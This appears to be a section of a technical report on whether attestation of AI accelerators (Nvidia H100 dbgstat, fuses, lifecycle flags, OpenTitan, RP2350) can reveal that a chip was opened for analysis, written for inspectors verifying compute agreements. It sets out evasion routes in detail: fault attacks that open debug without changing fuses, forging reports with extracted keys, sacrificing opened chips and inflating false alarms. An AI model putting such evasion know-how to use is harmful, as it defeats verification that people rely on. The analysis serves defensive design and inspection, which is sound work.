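- `dbgstat` shows whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled or disabled.

Nvidia uses only the lowest two of the five dbgstat levels, so an H100 whose debug session ended ten minutes ago would count as "disabled". Nvidia's list of claims also lacks lifecycle state, uptime and boot count, so a verifier can't use the list to tell whether a GPU restarted between two reports.

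The claim also applies to the GPU as a whole, although the GPU contains several processors with their own firmware. Nvidia's guide doesn't specify whether "disabled" covers all of them, including whichever one signs the report.

Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* lists the same two dbgstat values for NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs inside a server. Nvidia added this claim for the switches in version 3.0, so a verifier still using version 2.0 gets a debug status only for the GPUs.

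### Where "disabled" comes from

Nvidia's guide defines dbgstat but doesn't explain how the verifier determines it. The verifier may read the debug state from one of the GPU's signed records, or it may infer that debug is closed when all the GPU's measurements match the production values.

In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, a Google Cloud customer with the username lripoll96 (2026) describes an H100 that passed attestation after a fresh start and failed after a reboot. It failed on 19 February, passed on 1 March, and failed again on 2 March. In both failures, record 9, which the verifier labels only as "Firmware", had the same incorrect value. The signature, certificates, nonce and version numbers were fine. In the failing result, measres was "fail", while secboot and dbgstat were null.

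A null debug status in a correctly signed report is what we would expect if the verifier infers the debug state from the measurements. Once a measurement fails, the verifier has no basis for concluding that debug is closed, so it leaves the field empty. If it had read the debug state from a dedicated record, a mismatch in record 9 would be no reason to drop it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because lripoll96 mentions that Nvidia has an internal ticket for the nulls and treats them as a known issue, so the verifier may have read a value and lost it through a bug.

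The difference changes the meaning of each value:

| dbgstat | If the verifier reads the debug state | If the verifier infers it from the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | The GPU reported that debug was closed | Every measurement matched |
| enabled | The GPU reported that debug was open | It is unclear what would produce this value |
| null | The verifier failed to read the value, or lost it | At least one measurement didn't match |

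The published results don't show which column is right, but the source code of Nvidia's verification software could. Nvidia publishes it in a project called nvtrust. A party that runs the verifier itself can find the lines that set dbgstat in its version. If it uses Nvidia's remote service instead, it would still have to trust that the service works the same way.

If "disabled" is inferred from a successful measres, it adds no evidence, and an inspector who counts both is counting the same evidence twice. A verifier's rules also need to handle a null dbgstat. If they reject a GPU only when dbgstat is "enabled", the rebooted H100 would pass that test even though its debug status is missing.

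If the accelerator from the earlier example, which had a debug session on day 10 and a restart on day 11, were an H100, a report from the middle of the session might give "enabled" if the verifier reads the debug state. If the verifier infers the state instead, the report might give null if opening debug disturbs a measurement, or could even give "disabled" if no measurement covers the debug interface. On day 12, the claim would be "disabled" in every case unless the session burned a fuse that the GPU measures.

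### DevTools mode

Nvidia's confidential computing has a production mode and a developer mode called DevTools. A GPU in DevTools mode follows the same steps as one in production mode, but with the protection relaxed so that developers can debug and profile their programs. This makes it closer to the DEBUG bit of an SGX enclave than to an open JTAG port, and turning it on doesn't require attaching a cable.

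Gu and colleagues found evidence that the GPU can store its confidential-computing setting in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. If DevTools uses the same storage, an operator can turn it on and later off again, and the setting itself will not show that it was ever on.

It is less clear how attestation handles a GPU in DevTools mode. None of the 31 GPU claims identifies the mode. lripoll96 confirmed that the H100 was in production mode by running Nvidia's command-line tool inside the virtual machine. The tool reported the environment as "PRODUCTION". This is enough for an owner checking their own machine, but a remote verifier shouldn't rely on it because the output comes from software in the virtual machine, not from a signed claim.

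DevTools mode might still affect the signed report indirectly. It could change one of the 64 measurements, in which case measres would be "fail" and dbgstat might be null, or Nvidia could count it as an enabled debug facility. It could also have no effect. The answer isn't clear from Nvidia's claims guide, but anyone with an H100 can find out by putting it in DevTools mode and requesting a report. A verifier should run this test before treating "disabled" as evidence that the operator couldn't access a safeguard's memory.

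### Fuses that sort the firmware

Nvidia signs its GPU firmware, and the GPU checks the signatures as it starts. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the procedure on GPUs where the Foundation Security Processor controls it:

1. The Foundation Security Processor completes its own secure boot, while the driver waits.
2. The driver sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, the signatures, and settings for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources.
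3. The Foundation Security Processor checks that firmware and starts it, and the firmware then loads the main software of the GPU System Processor.

The driver runs on the host, which the GPU's holder may control. The driver delivers the firmware, but the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

Chip makers often sign firmware for development parts separately, because it may contain debugging functions that would be dangerous on a customer's chip. A debug-disable fuse can enforce the separation. The chip accepts debug-signed firmware until the maker burns the fuse, and after that it accepts only production-signed firmware.

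Open driver code shows that Nvidia's signature checks involve fuses. Nova, a newer open driver for Nvidia GPUs in the Linux kernel, reads an identifier from the header of a firmware image to find the right fuse register. The header also contains the number of signatures in the image and a list of their versions, which the driver uses to choose a valid signature. The version numbers suggest that the check is meant to keep old firmware with known flaws off newer or updated chips. These fields don't establish that the same check separates debug-signed from production-signed firmware.

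The name of the default file of driver reference values in Nvidia's command-line verifier, `RIM_GH100PROD.swidtag`, is a hint of such a separation. GH100 is the chip in the H100, and "PROD" presumably stands for production. If development parts run different firmware, their measurements wouldn't match this file, so attestation would reject them even without a claim identifying them as development parts.

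That would be useful to a verifier who worried that a holder had obtained development GPUs, but much less useful for detecting whether someone has opened a production GPU. Nvidia would have burned the debug-disable fuse in the factory, and the fuse would stay burned through a later authorised unlock, an induced fault or a probing session. An H100 that spent a month in a laboratory would therefore still be a production part running production firmware.

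### Blackwell and later chips

Nvidia's claims guide appears to be written for GPUs older than Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. Its architecture check mentions only Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere. None of the guide's three versions has a lifetime debug claim.

Nvidia's newer network chips might be a better place to look. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the NVLink6 switch, which connects GPUs, now supports attestation through SPDM, as do several network adapters up to the ConnectX-9. Nvidia publishes reference values for these devices. But the document gives the SPDM version as 1.1, and the lifetime flag described earlier comes from version 1.4.0, where it is optional, so a verifier shouldn't assume that the switch has it.

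Certificates on some of these devices also contain evidence about the hardware. Those on Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, include one hash that covers the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and another that covers the firmware that runs afterwards. If the hardware configuration includes the debug state, opening debug would change the first hash, but the description isn't detailed enough to tell whether it does. The card stores these hashes in a certificate field that the Trusted Computing Group reserves for DiceTcbInfo, the extension with the debug flag, so software that looks there for the flag will find the hashes instead.

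### One report for the processor and the GPU

An AI server contains general-purpose processors as well as GPUs, and a customer usually wants to check both before sending any secrets. In a May 2026 draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel(r) Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia propose a common format for the result. The draft covers a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX in Microsoft's cloud and one or more Nvidia GPUs.

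The draft has several debug claims for the processor's side, all of which describe software. One shows whether the virtual machine runs in TDX debug mode, and others cover debugging of the boot process, the hypervisor and the operating system kernel. The draft has no dbgstat or lifecycle claim for the GPU. The verifier copies only the manufacturer and the model from the GPU's evidence.

That leaves a comparison with reference values. The draft calls a measurement matched if it agrees with a reference value, mismatched if it disagrees with one, and unmatched if the verifier has no reference value for it. In the draft's sample result, the Blackwell GPU's hardware configuration is matched, but an entry called "GB100 Fuses" and one for some of the firmware are unmatched. The GPU's overall status and hardware rating are still "affirming", the favourable result.

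The sample is probably a mock-up, because its measurements belong to a GB100, a Blackwell chip, while its model field decodes to "GH100", a Hopper chip. Even so, it suggests that the format's designers find it acceptable for a GPU to pass when nobody has compared its fuses with anything.

This may be because fuses hold values unique to each chip, such as its identity key. A hash that included them would differ on every GPU, so Nvidia couldn't publish one reference value for all of them. An inspector could get around this by recording each GPU's fuse measurement on delivery and comparing it with later reports. Any change would mean that a fuse had been burned in between, perhaps during an authorised repair. The draft makes the original evidence optional in the result, so the inspector would need to arrange for it to be included.

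Another claim in the draft shows whether every DiceTcbInfo structure in the GPU's certificates matches the reference values. If Nvidia fills in the debug flag there, a change in debug state could turn this claim from true to false. But the claim gives one result for everything in those structures, including firmware versions, so a false result wouldn't identify debug as the cause. The flag would also show only the current debug state.

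Kostal and colleagues acknowledge that their result reflects only the machine's state when it produced its evidence, and that any later change requires a new attestation. They designed the attestation for a customer deciding whether to release a key, not for an inspector who wants to know what happened to the GPU last month.

The draft includes a claim for the purpose of each GPU report, because a GPU can return a report through the virtual machine or through a separate management channel. The management channel would let an inspector query the GPUs in a data centre without going through the customers' virtual machines, and the purpose claim would stop an operator from passing off one kind of report as the other.

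Combining the reports doesn't necessarily provide an independent check on the GPU. In Intel's existing service for joint attestation, Intel checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's response in its own signed result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. A government that doubted Nvidia's account of a GPU would have no more reason to believe it with Intel's signature attached.

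### AMD, Google and Apple

It is unclear what AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers report about hardware debug, and some related features are easy to mistake for an answer.

AMD's SEV-SNP reports include the debug permission for a virtual machine on an AMD general-purpose processor. An Instinct accelerator in the same server is a separate chip and would need its own report. Google's DICE profile, which any chip maker can adopt, has a mode byte with a value for debug. The profile's existence doesn't show that TPUs follow it, or that Google gives customers the resulting certificates.

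Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices on the company's own servers. The relevant flag there would be a production-fuse status, a simple lifecycle state that distinguishes chips with production fuses from development chips. A phone could use it to avoid sending data to a server built from development chips. Like Nvidia's debug-disable fuse, the flag would record a decision made in the factory and would not change if someone later opened a production chip.

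In the table below, "documented" means that a public specification has a named field for the information, and "absent" means that the published list of fields has none. "Unknown" means that such a field may or may not exist, so a verifier should ask the maker before treating it as "absent". The table covers only the accelerators and the switches between them, not the software debug flags of their host processors.

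| What the verifier receives | Current debug state | Lifecycle state | Debug history since boot | Debug history since manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU, claims in version 3.0 | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Nvidia H100, the 64 signed records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia NVSwitch, claims in version 3.0 | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Nvidia GPU, claims in the joint draft of 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
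| AMD Instinct | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google TPU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

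## Must opening a chip leave a trace?

According to the optimistic argument, a holder can't open an accelerator in a laboratory without leaving a mark that a remote verifier will later read. A lifetime debug flag shows that a chip can keep such a mark. The claim that the mark must appear is much stronger, and it depends on five premises:

1. The analysis uses a debug or test path.
2. Opening that path changes a state that the chip records.
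3. The record lasts until the chip's next report.
4. The analyst controls neither the hardware that produces the report nor the keys that sign it.
5. The opened chip has to report again under the same identity.

If all five are true, the verifier sees a trace. In the twelve-day example, the accelerator with a lifetime flag still reported the debug session after its restart. But the chip's report needs a field for the flag, and Nvidia's published GPU claims don't include one.

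A holder who wants to avoid leaving a trace needs only one of these premises to be false, and can choose which one to target. Someone might still discover the opening another way, for instance by noticing that a chip is missing, but nothing guarantees this.

### Evidence from three kinds of chip

The best-documented results concern the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller (a small chip for controlling devices) from the British computer maker Raspberry Pi. *Security through transparency* describes how the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. All four valid entries it received needed physical access to the chip. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired, found another weakness.

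A second group of results, mostly from 2025, concerns server processors from Intel and AMD. There is much less public evidence on AI accelerators. Gu and colleagues excluded attacks on the inside of the package from their study of the H100, so it doesn't show whether an H100 would resist attacks by a well-equipped laboratory.

The shortage of accelerator results is weak evidence that accelerators are safe. Researchers can ruin dozens of microcontrollers for very little money, but each ruined accelerator is expensive. Makers may also withhold what they know. Raspberry Pi writes that all chips have vulnerabilities and that "most vendors' strategy is not to talk about them".

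The microcontroller results don't carry over directly to an accelerator either, since it may use a different type of fuse and has a far more complicated package. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how difficult it would be to cause on an H100.

### The analysis uses a debug or test path

An analyst would rather use the debug port than open the package, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that the GPU disables JTAG debug access in confidential mode, which protects a customer's data. An analyst who wants to observe a safeguard running in that mode would have to re-enable the port or find another way to access the chip.

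A modern GPU is hard to probe because its package has many layers, dense wiring and protective coatings. Gu and colleagues therefore expect that probing would risk destroying the silicon.

Though difficult, probing a wire or imaging a memory can collect data without involving the debug logic. No debug signal changes and no lifecycle fuse burns, so the chip has no change to report. Raspberry Pi says one team came close to recovering individual stored bits from the RP2350 by imaging its one-time-programmable memory. The team believes its result applies broadly to memories of the same type, although it had not yet tested others.

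Nvidia doesn't promise protection against this kind of work. Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks on its GPUs into "basic" ones, which confidential mode is meant to withstand, and "sophisticated" ones, which are out of scope. Basic attacks include using a device to read the traffic on an external connection, such as the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. The GPU counters this by encrypting everything that enters or leaves it.

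Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who removes the GPU from the server or installs different firmware on it. It excludes one who opens the package to probe the internal connections or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is inside the package with the processor.

Such an exclusion defines what the maker is defending against, so an inspector can't use it to judge what a laboratory is able to do. It also affects the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, explains that the GPU doesn't encrypt this memory during operation because its threat model treats opening the package as "highly impractical". The GPU relies instead on access controls, which block software but not a probe. An analyst who did reach the memory might therefore find the data unencrypted.

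Designers can reduce what an analyst gets from a probe or an image. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as a pair of opposite bits, 01 or 10, to counter the imaging result. The technique as it stood revealed only whether a pair contained at least one 1. Both 01 and 10 do, so the analyst would learn nothing, though the chip would need twice as many fuses. OpenTitan passes its unlock tokens through a one-way function before storing them. Somebody who read the stored value would still need to find an input that produces it before the chip would accept a request.

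These measures protect secrets, but they don't record that anyone tried to read them. A sensor that detected an opened package could record the attempt if it had power at the time and could burn a fuse. Its result would need its own field, because neither dbgstat nor the debug flags in SPDM cover damage to the package.

The premise is therefore not true in general. It is a fair assumption about an analyst who has a modest budget and needs the chip to work afterwards, but not about a government laboratory with spare accelerators.

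### Opening the path changes a recorded state

The premise that opening a chip leaves a trace holds up well when the analyst uses the authorized procedure. On an OpenTitan chip, a successful request for the return state burns the new state into the fuses, and even a failed request raises a permanent counter. At least some fuse changes also affect what an AI accelerator reports. When Nvidia burns fuses to switch off faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs, the measurements that a verifier checks change too, although this procedure is a repair and not a debug unlock.

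An analyst who forces debug access instead of requesting it can leave the fuses unchanged. One winner of the RP2350 challenge induced a fault that made the chip start with debugging allowed, "regardless of the actual configuration written in the fuses", in Raspberry Pi's words. The fuses still held the setting that was supposed to keep debug closed. If that chip had reported its debug status by reading them, it would have wrongly reported that the port was closed.

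Something similar has happened with CPUs. In its 2024 reply about the extraction of its SGX keys, Intel said researchers had used old vulnerabilities to unlock processors without its authorisation.

How well a flag copes with a fault depends on where it gets its value:

| Source of the flag | After an authorised unlock | After a fault that opens the port |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle or permission fuses | Changes only if the unlock burns one of them | Doesn't change |
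| The unlock procedure | Changes | Doesn't change |
| The signal that opens the port | Changes | Changes while the signal is on |

The signal is the best source because it is closest to the event. But it turns off when the session ends, so to keep a record, the hardware would have to burn a fuse as soon as the signal turned on. An analyst who controls the chip's power could try to interrupt the burn.

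Designers mostly try to stop the fault from working, often by storing important values redundantly. In OpenTitan's lifecycle controller, each control signal has four bits, and only the pattern 1010 means "enable". The other fifteen patterns mean "disable", so a fault that forced every bit to 0 or every bit to 1 would leave debug closed.

The lifecycle state gets similar treatment. In the registers that OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* documents, the production state is number 17 and the return state is number 19. In binary these are 10001 and 10011, so a fault that changed a single bit could turn one into the other. The controller therefore repeats the five bits six times:

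`production: 10001 10001 10001 10001 10001 10001`

`return:     10011 10011 10011 10011 10011 10011`

A fault now has to change six particular bits and no others. The hardware also keeps decoding and checking the stored state while the chip runs, and if it finds an invalid pattern, it disables the chip as though somebody had scrapped it. OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* says this logic is built in hardware instead of software partly so that it can respond quickly.

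This response doesn't last, which limits its value to a verifier. OpenTitan doesn't write the emergency state to the fuses, so the next power cycle restores the chip to normal. The permanent counter may not help, because it counts requests to change the lifecycle state, and an analyst can induce a fault without making one. An analyst could fail a hundred times, restart the chip after each attempt, and return it with its recorded history unchanged.

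The RP2350 shows that a chip with fault detectors can still be vulnerable to fault attacks. Hextree found that the detectors caught many faults at their most sensitive setting but missed enough to leave attacks feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how hard it is to induce several faults reliably. The second change weakens the case for redundant encoding, a defence that assumes multiple precise faults are difficult to induce.

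A designer could make the chip burn a fuse whenever a detector goes off. This would leave evidence of failed attempts, but a faulty power supply might also set off the detector, and any fault the detector missed would not burn the fuse.

Opening a chip therefore leaves a trace when the unlock is authorised and the maker designed the chip to record it, but at least some faults can open microcontrollers without leaving one. It is not publicly known whether a fault could open debug on an H100 without changing the chip's report.

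### The record lasts until the next report

A designer can do more to ensure that opening a chip leaves a trace than to make the other premises true. Most current flags don't leave a lasting trace, because they clear when the chip restarts, and the holder decides when to restart it. A lifetime flag in a fuse, burned before access opens, solves this problem because it survives a restart.

An analyst might still attack the flag itself, for example by inducing a fault that makes the chip misread the burned fuse as unburned. But the chip would read the fuse correctly the next time it started, so the holder would have to induce the fault again after every restart for as long as the accelerator stayed in service. Doing that in a working data centre, on a schedule the verifier partly controls, is much harder than doing it once on a laboratory bench.

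An attacker might also write to the fuses without authorisation. According to Raspberry Pi, a weakness that Hextree found on the RP2350 allowed a user to read and write the one-time-programmable memory even when the chip's configuration forbade it. Such a weakness threatens the chip's secrets, but it need not let an attacker erase evidence that the chip was opened. If a burned fuse means "somebody has opened debug", writing can only add to the evidence. The designer has to keep that property throughout the record, which rules out any scheme that lets a newer entry replace an older one. A verifier should treat a damaged record as suspicious, not as empty.

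A laboratory that can alter the circuit is a harder case, because no record on a chip is entirely safe from someone who can rewire it. But the laboratory would risk destroying the chip, and would have to leave the rest of the attestation system intact.

The premise is false for an ordinary debug flag and largely true for a well-made lifetime flag. It is probably the easiest of the five to fix, since a basic lifetime record needs one fuse and some firmware to report it.

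### The analyst controls neither the reporting hardware nor its keys

Even a perfect record that a chip was opened is useless if the analyst who opened it can forge the chip's report. To guard against this, the H100 lets only its SEC2 security processor read the identity key, and some other chips change or withhold their keys when debug access opens.

The published results from server processors are discouraging. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on its processors' memory connections, can expose data that SGX protects, including attestation keys. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a later attack by some of the same researchers that extended the WireTap work to newer Xeon processors.

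These attacks don't have to change the chip's own record. A thief can use a copied key to sign a forged report on another computer, so the verifier never sees the real chip's lifetime flag.

Controlling the reporting hardware has much the same effect. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a way for someone with physical access to run code on the AMD Security Processor, which handles the signed reports for protected virtual machines. An analyst who did this might be able to change a report before the chip signs it, without extracting the key.

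Both makers regard attacks of this kind as outside what their products promise:

- Intel did not plan to issue a public vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its position didn't change after TEE.fail.
- AMD plans no mitigation for the later attack, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It took the same line on an earlier physical attack in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.
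- AMD did release fixes for the attack on its security processor as an extra layer of defence, while maintaining that the attack was out of scope.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects to makers excluding physical attacks, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud service, whose operator guards its buildings and has a business to protect, but the objection is right when the chip's holder is the party under suspicion.

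None of these results involves extracting an AI accelerator's own identity key, but they do affect accelerators indirectly. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports the researchers' claim that keys from the host processor can undermine Nvidia's GPU confidential computing and let an attacker run AI workloads without its protection. The GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor, so if someone can forge that machine's report, a verifier may have a genuine report from a genuine GPU and still not know whether that GPU is doing the work in question.

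The same attacks would be harder to carry out on a GPU's memory because it is inside the package, whereas a server's main memory is on separate modules. But the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory during operation, so the package has to provide much of the protection. An attacker who read the GPU's memory might still not get the identity key. Gu and colleagues warn that the memory may contain keys that protect data in transit, but only SEC2 can read the identity key.

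The usual countermeasures limit the damage from a stolen key. If 10,000 accelerators each have their own attestation key and a laboratory extracts one, the reports from the other 9,999 are as reliable as before.

Revoking the stolen key's certificate would stop the forged reports, but someone has to discover the theft first, and copying a key doesn't change the original. A verifier might notice if the real chip and the thief both sent reports, since the uptimes and boot counts would be hard to reconcile. A careful thief would avoid this by keeping the real chip offline and using the copied key to send reports in its place.

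Intel suggests another check, in which the owner of a group of servers shows which ones it controls by identifying their platform certificates during attestation. A customer can then judge how well the owner protects them. An inspector could use this to reject a report signed with a key from a processor that isn't on the agreed list. The check wouldn't help if the owner had extracted the key from one of its listed machines.

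A maker can also fix the flaw and let verifiers require the fix. AMD lists a "Platform Info Bit" alongside each of its updates, presumably so a verifier can look for it in a report. The update prevents anyone from exploiting the flaw afterward but doesn't show whether anyone did so before.

So the premise fails on some server processors when the holder has physical access, and their makers don't claim otherwise. It remains unrefuted for an accelerator's own keys, though nobody has shown publicly that those keys would withstand an attack by a determined laboratory.

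### The opened chip has to report again

A verifier can expect an accelerator to come back because it is expensive and its holder bought it to do work. An agreement could strengthen that expectation by requiring every listed chip to report at regular intervals, so that a long absence would need an explanation.

The holder can choose to sacrifice some chips. Twenty accelerators are 0.2% of a stock of 10,000, and a laboratory that doesn't have to return them can use methods that would otherwise be too destructive. The opened chips never report again, while the other 9,980 continue to send clean and truthful reports.

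The laboratory's findings may apply to those other chips. When Raspberry Pi announced the fault that opened debug on the RP2350, there was no mitigation, and the company expected to address the fault in a later revision of the silicon. Every chip of the existing revision therefore had the same weakness, including those that no researcher had touched. Repeating an attack can also take less work than developing it. Another winner described months of work with many dead ends, most of which somebody following the published account could skip.

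Designers reply by giving each chip its own secrets, so that the contents of one are useless against the next. OpenTitan's documentation shows how far this can go and where it stops:

| What a laboratory might learn from one chip | The same on other chips? | Use against an unopened chip |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's layout and its flaws | Yes, within the same revision | Makes a later attack easier to plan |
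| The token that activates a chip fresh from fabrication | Yes | None once the chip has left that state |
| The constant that scrambles secrets in the fuses | Yes | Only helps someone who has also read that chip's fuses |
| The tokens for the test and return states | The maker can make them different | None if they are different |

The shared scrambling constant is a compromise because, according to OpenTitan, the chip has no other permanent place to keep a secret key for this purpose. OpenTitan suggests that a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a value from tiny manufacturing differences, could instead give each chip a different key.

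Unique secrets do not address the first row, because all accelerators of one model have essentially the same circuit and can run the same firmware. An analyst can study a safeguard on one accelerator and look for a way to bypass it on the rest. If the bypass uses a software flaw, the holder may be able to use it without opening a second chip. If it requires inducing a fault, the holder has to do physical work on each accelerator. This limits how many accelerators the holder can bypass, but the work may still leave no record on any of them.

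No debug or lifecycle flag can make this premise true, because the verifier never receives a report from the chip that holds the evidence. Inventory checks are the better remedy. The maker could give inspectors a list of every accelerator it sold, and the inspectors could compare the serial numbers with those in the racks. If a holder claimed that a missing accelerator had broken down, the inspectors could ask for the remains, since an opened package is much easier to recognise by examining it than by reading an attestation report.

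The inventory has to start at the factory and follow each chip through every sale. Otherwise, a chip that the holder bought from a smuggler, or before the agreement began, may not be on the list, and the holder can take it to the laboratory without any listed chip going missing.

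## How much a flag should change an inspector's mind

An inspector with a list of every accelerator still has to decide which ones to examine. An alarm can help with that decision. Here, an alarm means any report that a verifier would question, such as one showing a set debug bit, an unexpected lifecycle state, or a measurement that doesn't match its reference value. However, some opened chips produce clean reports because the analyst avoided the debug logic or forged the report, and some unopened chips raise alarms for innocent reasons.

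### Innocent alarms

Authorised repair is the most obvious innocent cause. If the maker opens debug to find out why a chip crashes, that session will set any lifetime flag. The maker might then refurbish the chip and sell it to somebody else, perhaps without paperwork explaining its debug history. A development chip that a supplier puts into a production server by mistake may also report a development state or fail the comparison with production firmware, even though nobody has opened it in a laboratory. Developer settings such as Nvidia's DevTools mode might change a report too.

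Software faults also raise alarms. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings as one possible reason for a mismatched measurement, alongside altered hardware, altered software and harmful activity. Many checks fail before the verifier compares any measurements, for example because Nvidia has no reference values for the installed driver, a certificate has expired, or the network drops the request. These failures are weak evidence about the chip's physical condition, so a verifier that logs every failed check as possible tampering will produce far more false alarms than one that logs the reason for each failure.

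The reference values can also be wrong. Nvidia's *Known Issues* discusses which value from a GPU's certificates its reference file should use. If a maker publishes the wrong value, every sound chip with that firmware will presumably fail the same check. An inspector can recognise this fairly easily, because thousands of chips would fail together after an update, whereas a laboratory would normally open a few at a time.

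A chip that stops responding is harder to interpret. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a small Nvidia desktop computer describes a GPU that worked for more than 40 hours and then failed to start, with a secure-boot timeout at every attempt. Nvidia's support staff told the owner to get confirmation on the company's forum before returning it. A remote inspector would have seen a working chip stop responding and then perhaps be sent for repair. A holder sending a chip to a laboratory could make it look the same.

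### The HBM3 repair

Nvidia has documented one false alarm that closely resembles the trace an inspector looks for, because it comes from a fuse. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 use a high-bandwidth memory called HBM3. The GPU reaches this memory through several channels, and a fault in one of them can lead an owner to return the whole GPU. To avoid unnecessary returns, Nvidia introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs. Pre-return diagnostics program fuses that permanently switch off the faulty channels, and the GPU can then keep working normally.

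The repair changes the physical measurements that a verifier checks. Drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. Nvidia lists five affected driver versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The range in the advisory's title ends at 550.90.12, so it leaves out 550.113. An operator running 550.113 who read only the title might wrongly rule out the repair as the cause of the failure.

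Nvidia recommends upgrading to r550.127.05 or later. It tells operators who see failures before upgrading to show the advisory to their security teams as confirmation that the cause is a known hardware change and not a breach. The advisory establishes that these repairs happen, but it can't confirm that one caused the mismatch on a particular GPU, because some other alteration could also produce a mismatch.

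Upgrading the driver is a better test. If the mismatch disappears, the memory repair probably caused it. Otherwise, the inspector needs another explanation. The newer reference values presumably accept both repaired and unrepaired GPUs, so after the upgrade, only a verifier that had kept a GPU's earlier measurements could detect that its fuses had changed.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants accelerators to keep a permanent debug record, because burning a fuse after the GPU left the factory affected its attestation. But the verifier received only a mismatch, which could have come from a memory repair or a laboratory visit. If operators run the diagnostics themselves and never send the GPU back, Nvidia may have no record of the repair, and the inspector would have to rely on the operator's own log.

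### An example with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a country holds 100,000 accelerators and has secretly opened 10 of them. Over the following year, half of the opened chips raise an alarm, and so do 0.1% of the others. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any real accelerator. Rounded to whole chips, they give:

| | Alarm | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 5 | 5 | 10 |
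| Not opened | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 105 | 99,895 | 100,000 |

The inspector wants to know how likely it is that a chip with an alarm is one of the opened ones:

`share opened = opened chips with an alarm / all chips with an alarm = 5 / 105 = 4.8%`

Before the alarm, the probability that any given chip had been opened was 10 in 100,000, or 0.010%. The alarm raises that probability nearly 500-fold, but 20 out of 21 alarms still come from unopened chips. Unopened chips are so much more numerous that they produce more alarms than opened chips do, even at a low false-alarm rate.

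Service records can remove most of the false alarms. If they explain 95 of the 100, 5 unexplained alarms from unopened chips and 5 from opened ones remain, so about half of the remaining alarms come from opened chips. This assumes that the records don't explain any of the alarms from opened chips. A holder who knew about the records could choose to open chips with a genuine repair in their history, so that the repair would explain the alarm. If the records explained 95% of the alarms in both groups, the share from opened chips would still be 4.8%, as it was before the check.

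A clean report has much less effect. It halves the probability that a chip has been opened, from 0.01% to 0.005%, since 5 of the 99,895 chips without an alarm have been opened.

A clean record across the whole country is weaker evidence than it seems, because the opened chips' chances of raising an alarm aren't independent. A laboratory that learns to open one chip without a trace will use the same method on the other nine. If each of the 10 opened chips has a one-in-two chance of raising an alarm, and the uncertainty is mainly about whether such a method exists, the chance that all 10 escape is closer to one half than to the 1 in 1,024 that independent chances would give.

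The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Opened chips with an alarm | Unopened chips with an alarm | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| One in ten opened chips raises an alarm | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| The false-alarm rate is 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The country has opened 1,000 chips | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| The opened chips never report again | 0 | 100 | 0% |

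If the holder sacrifices the chips it opens, every alarm is false, so an inspector who only follows up alarms will never detect the laboratory's work.

The holder could also raise the false-alarm rate. It could leave repaired GPUs on an old driver, or put development parts in its racks, until the inspector had a thousand false alarms to investigate. An agreement could discourage this by setting a minimum driver version and by counting an avoidable alarm as itself a breach.

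How often the verifier requests reports also matters. The example assumes that 0.1% of unopened chips raise a false alarm in a year. If instead every daily report had a separate 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the inspector would face about 100 new false alarms each day, and roughly 31% of unopened chips would raise at least one within a year. Daily requests are useful only if the verifier can filter out temporary faults automatically.

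### What the inspector can do next

When an alarm arrives, the inspector should save the report and request another with a new nonce before anybody restarts the machine. Nvidia advises users with a mismatched measurement to reset the device, reload the driver and run attestation again. This is sensible for a customer who wants a working GPU, but the reset could clear the debug flag and destroy the evidence. If the problem persists, Nvidia tells the user to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner, who may be the suspect in an international inspection.

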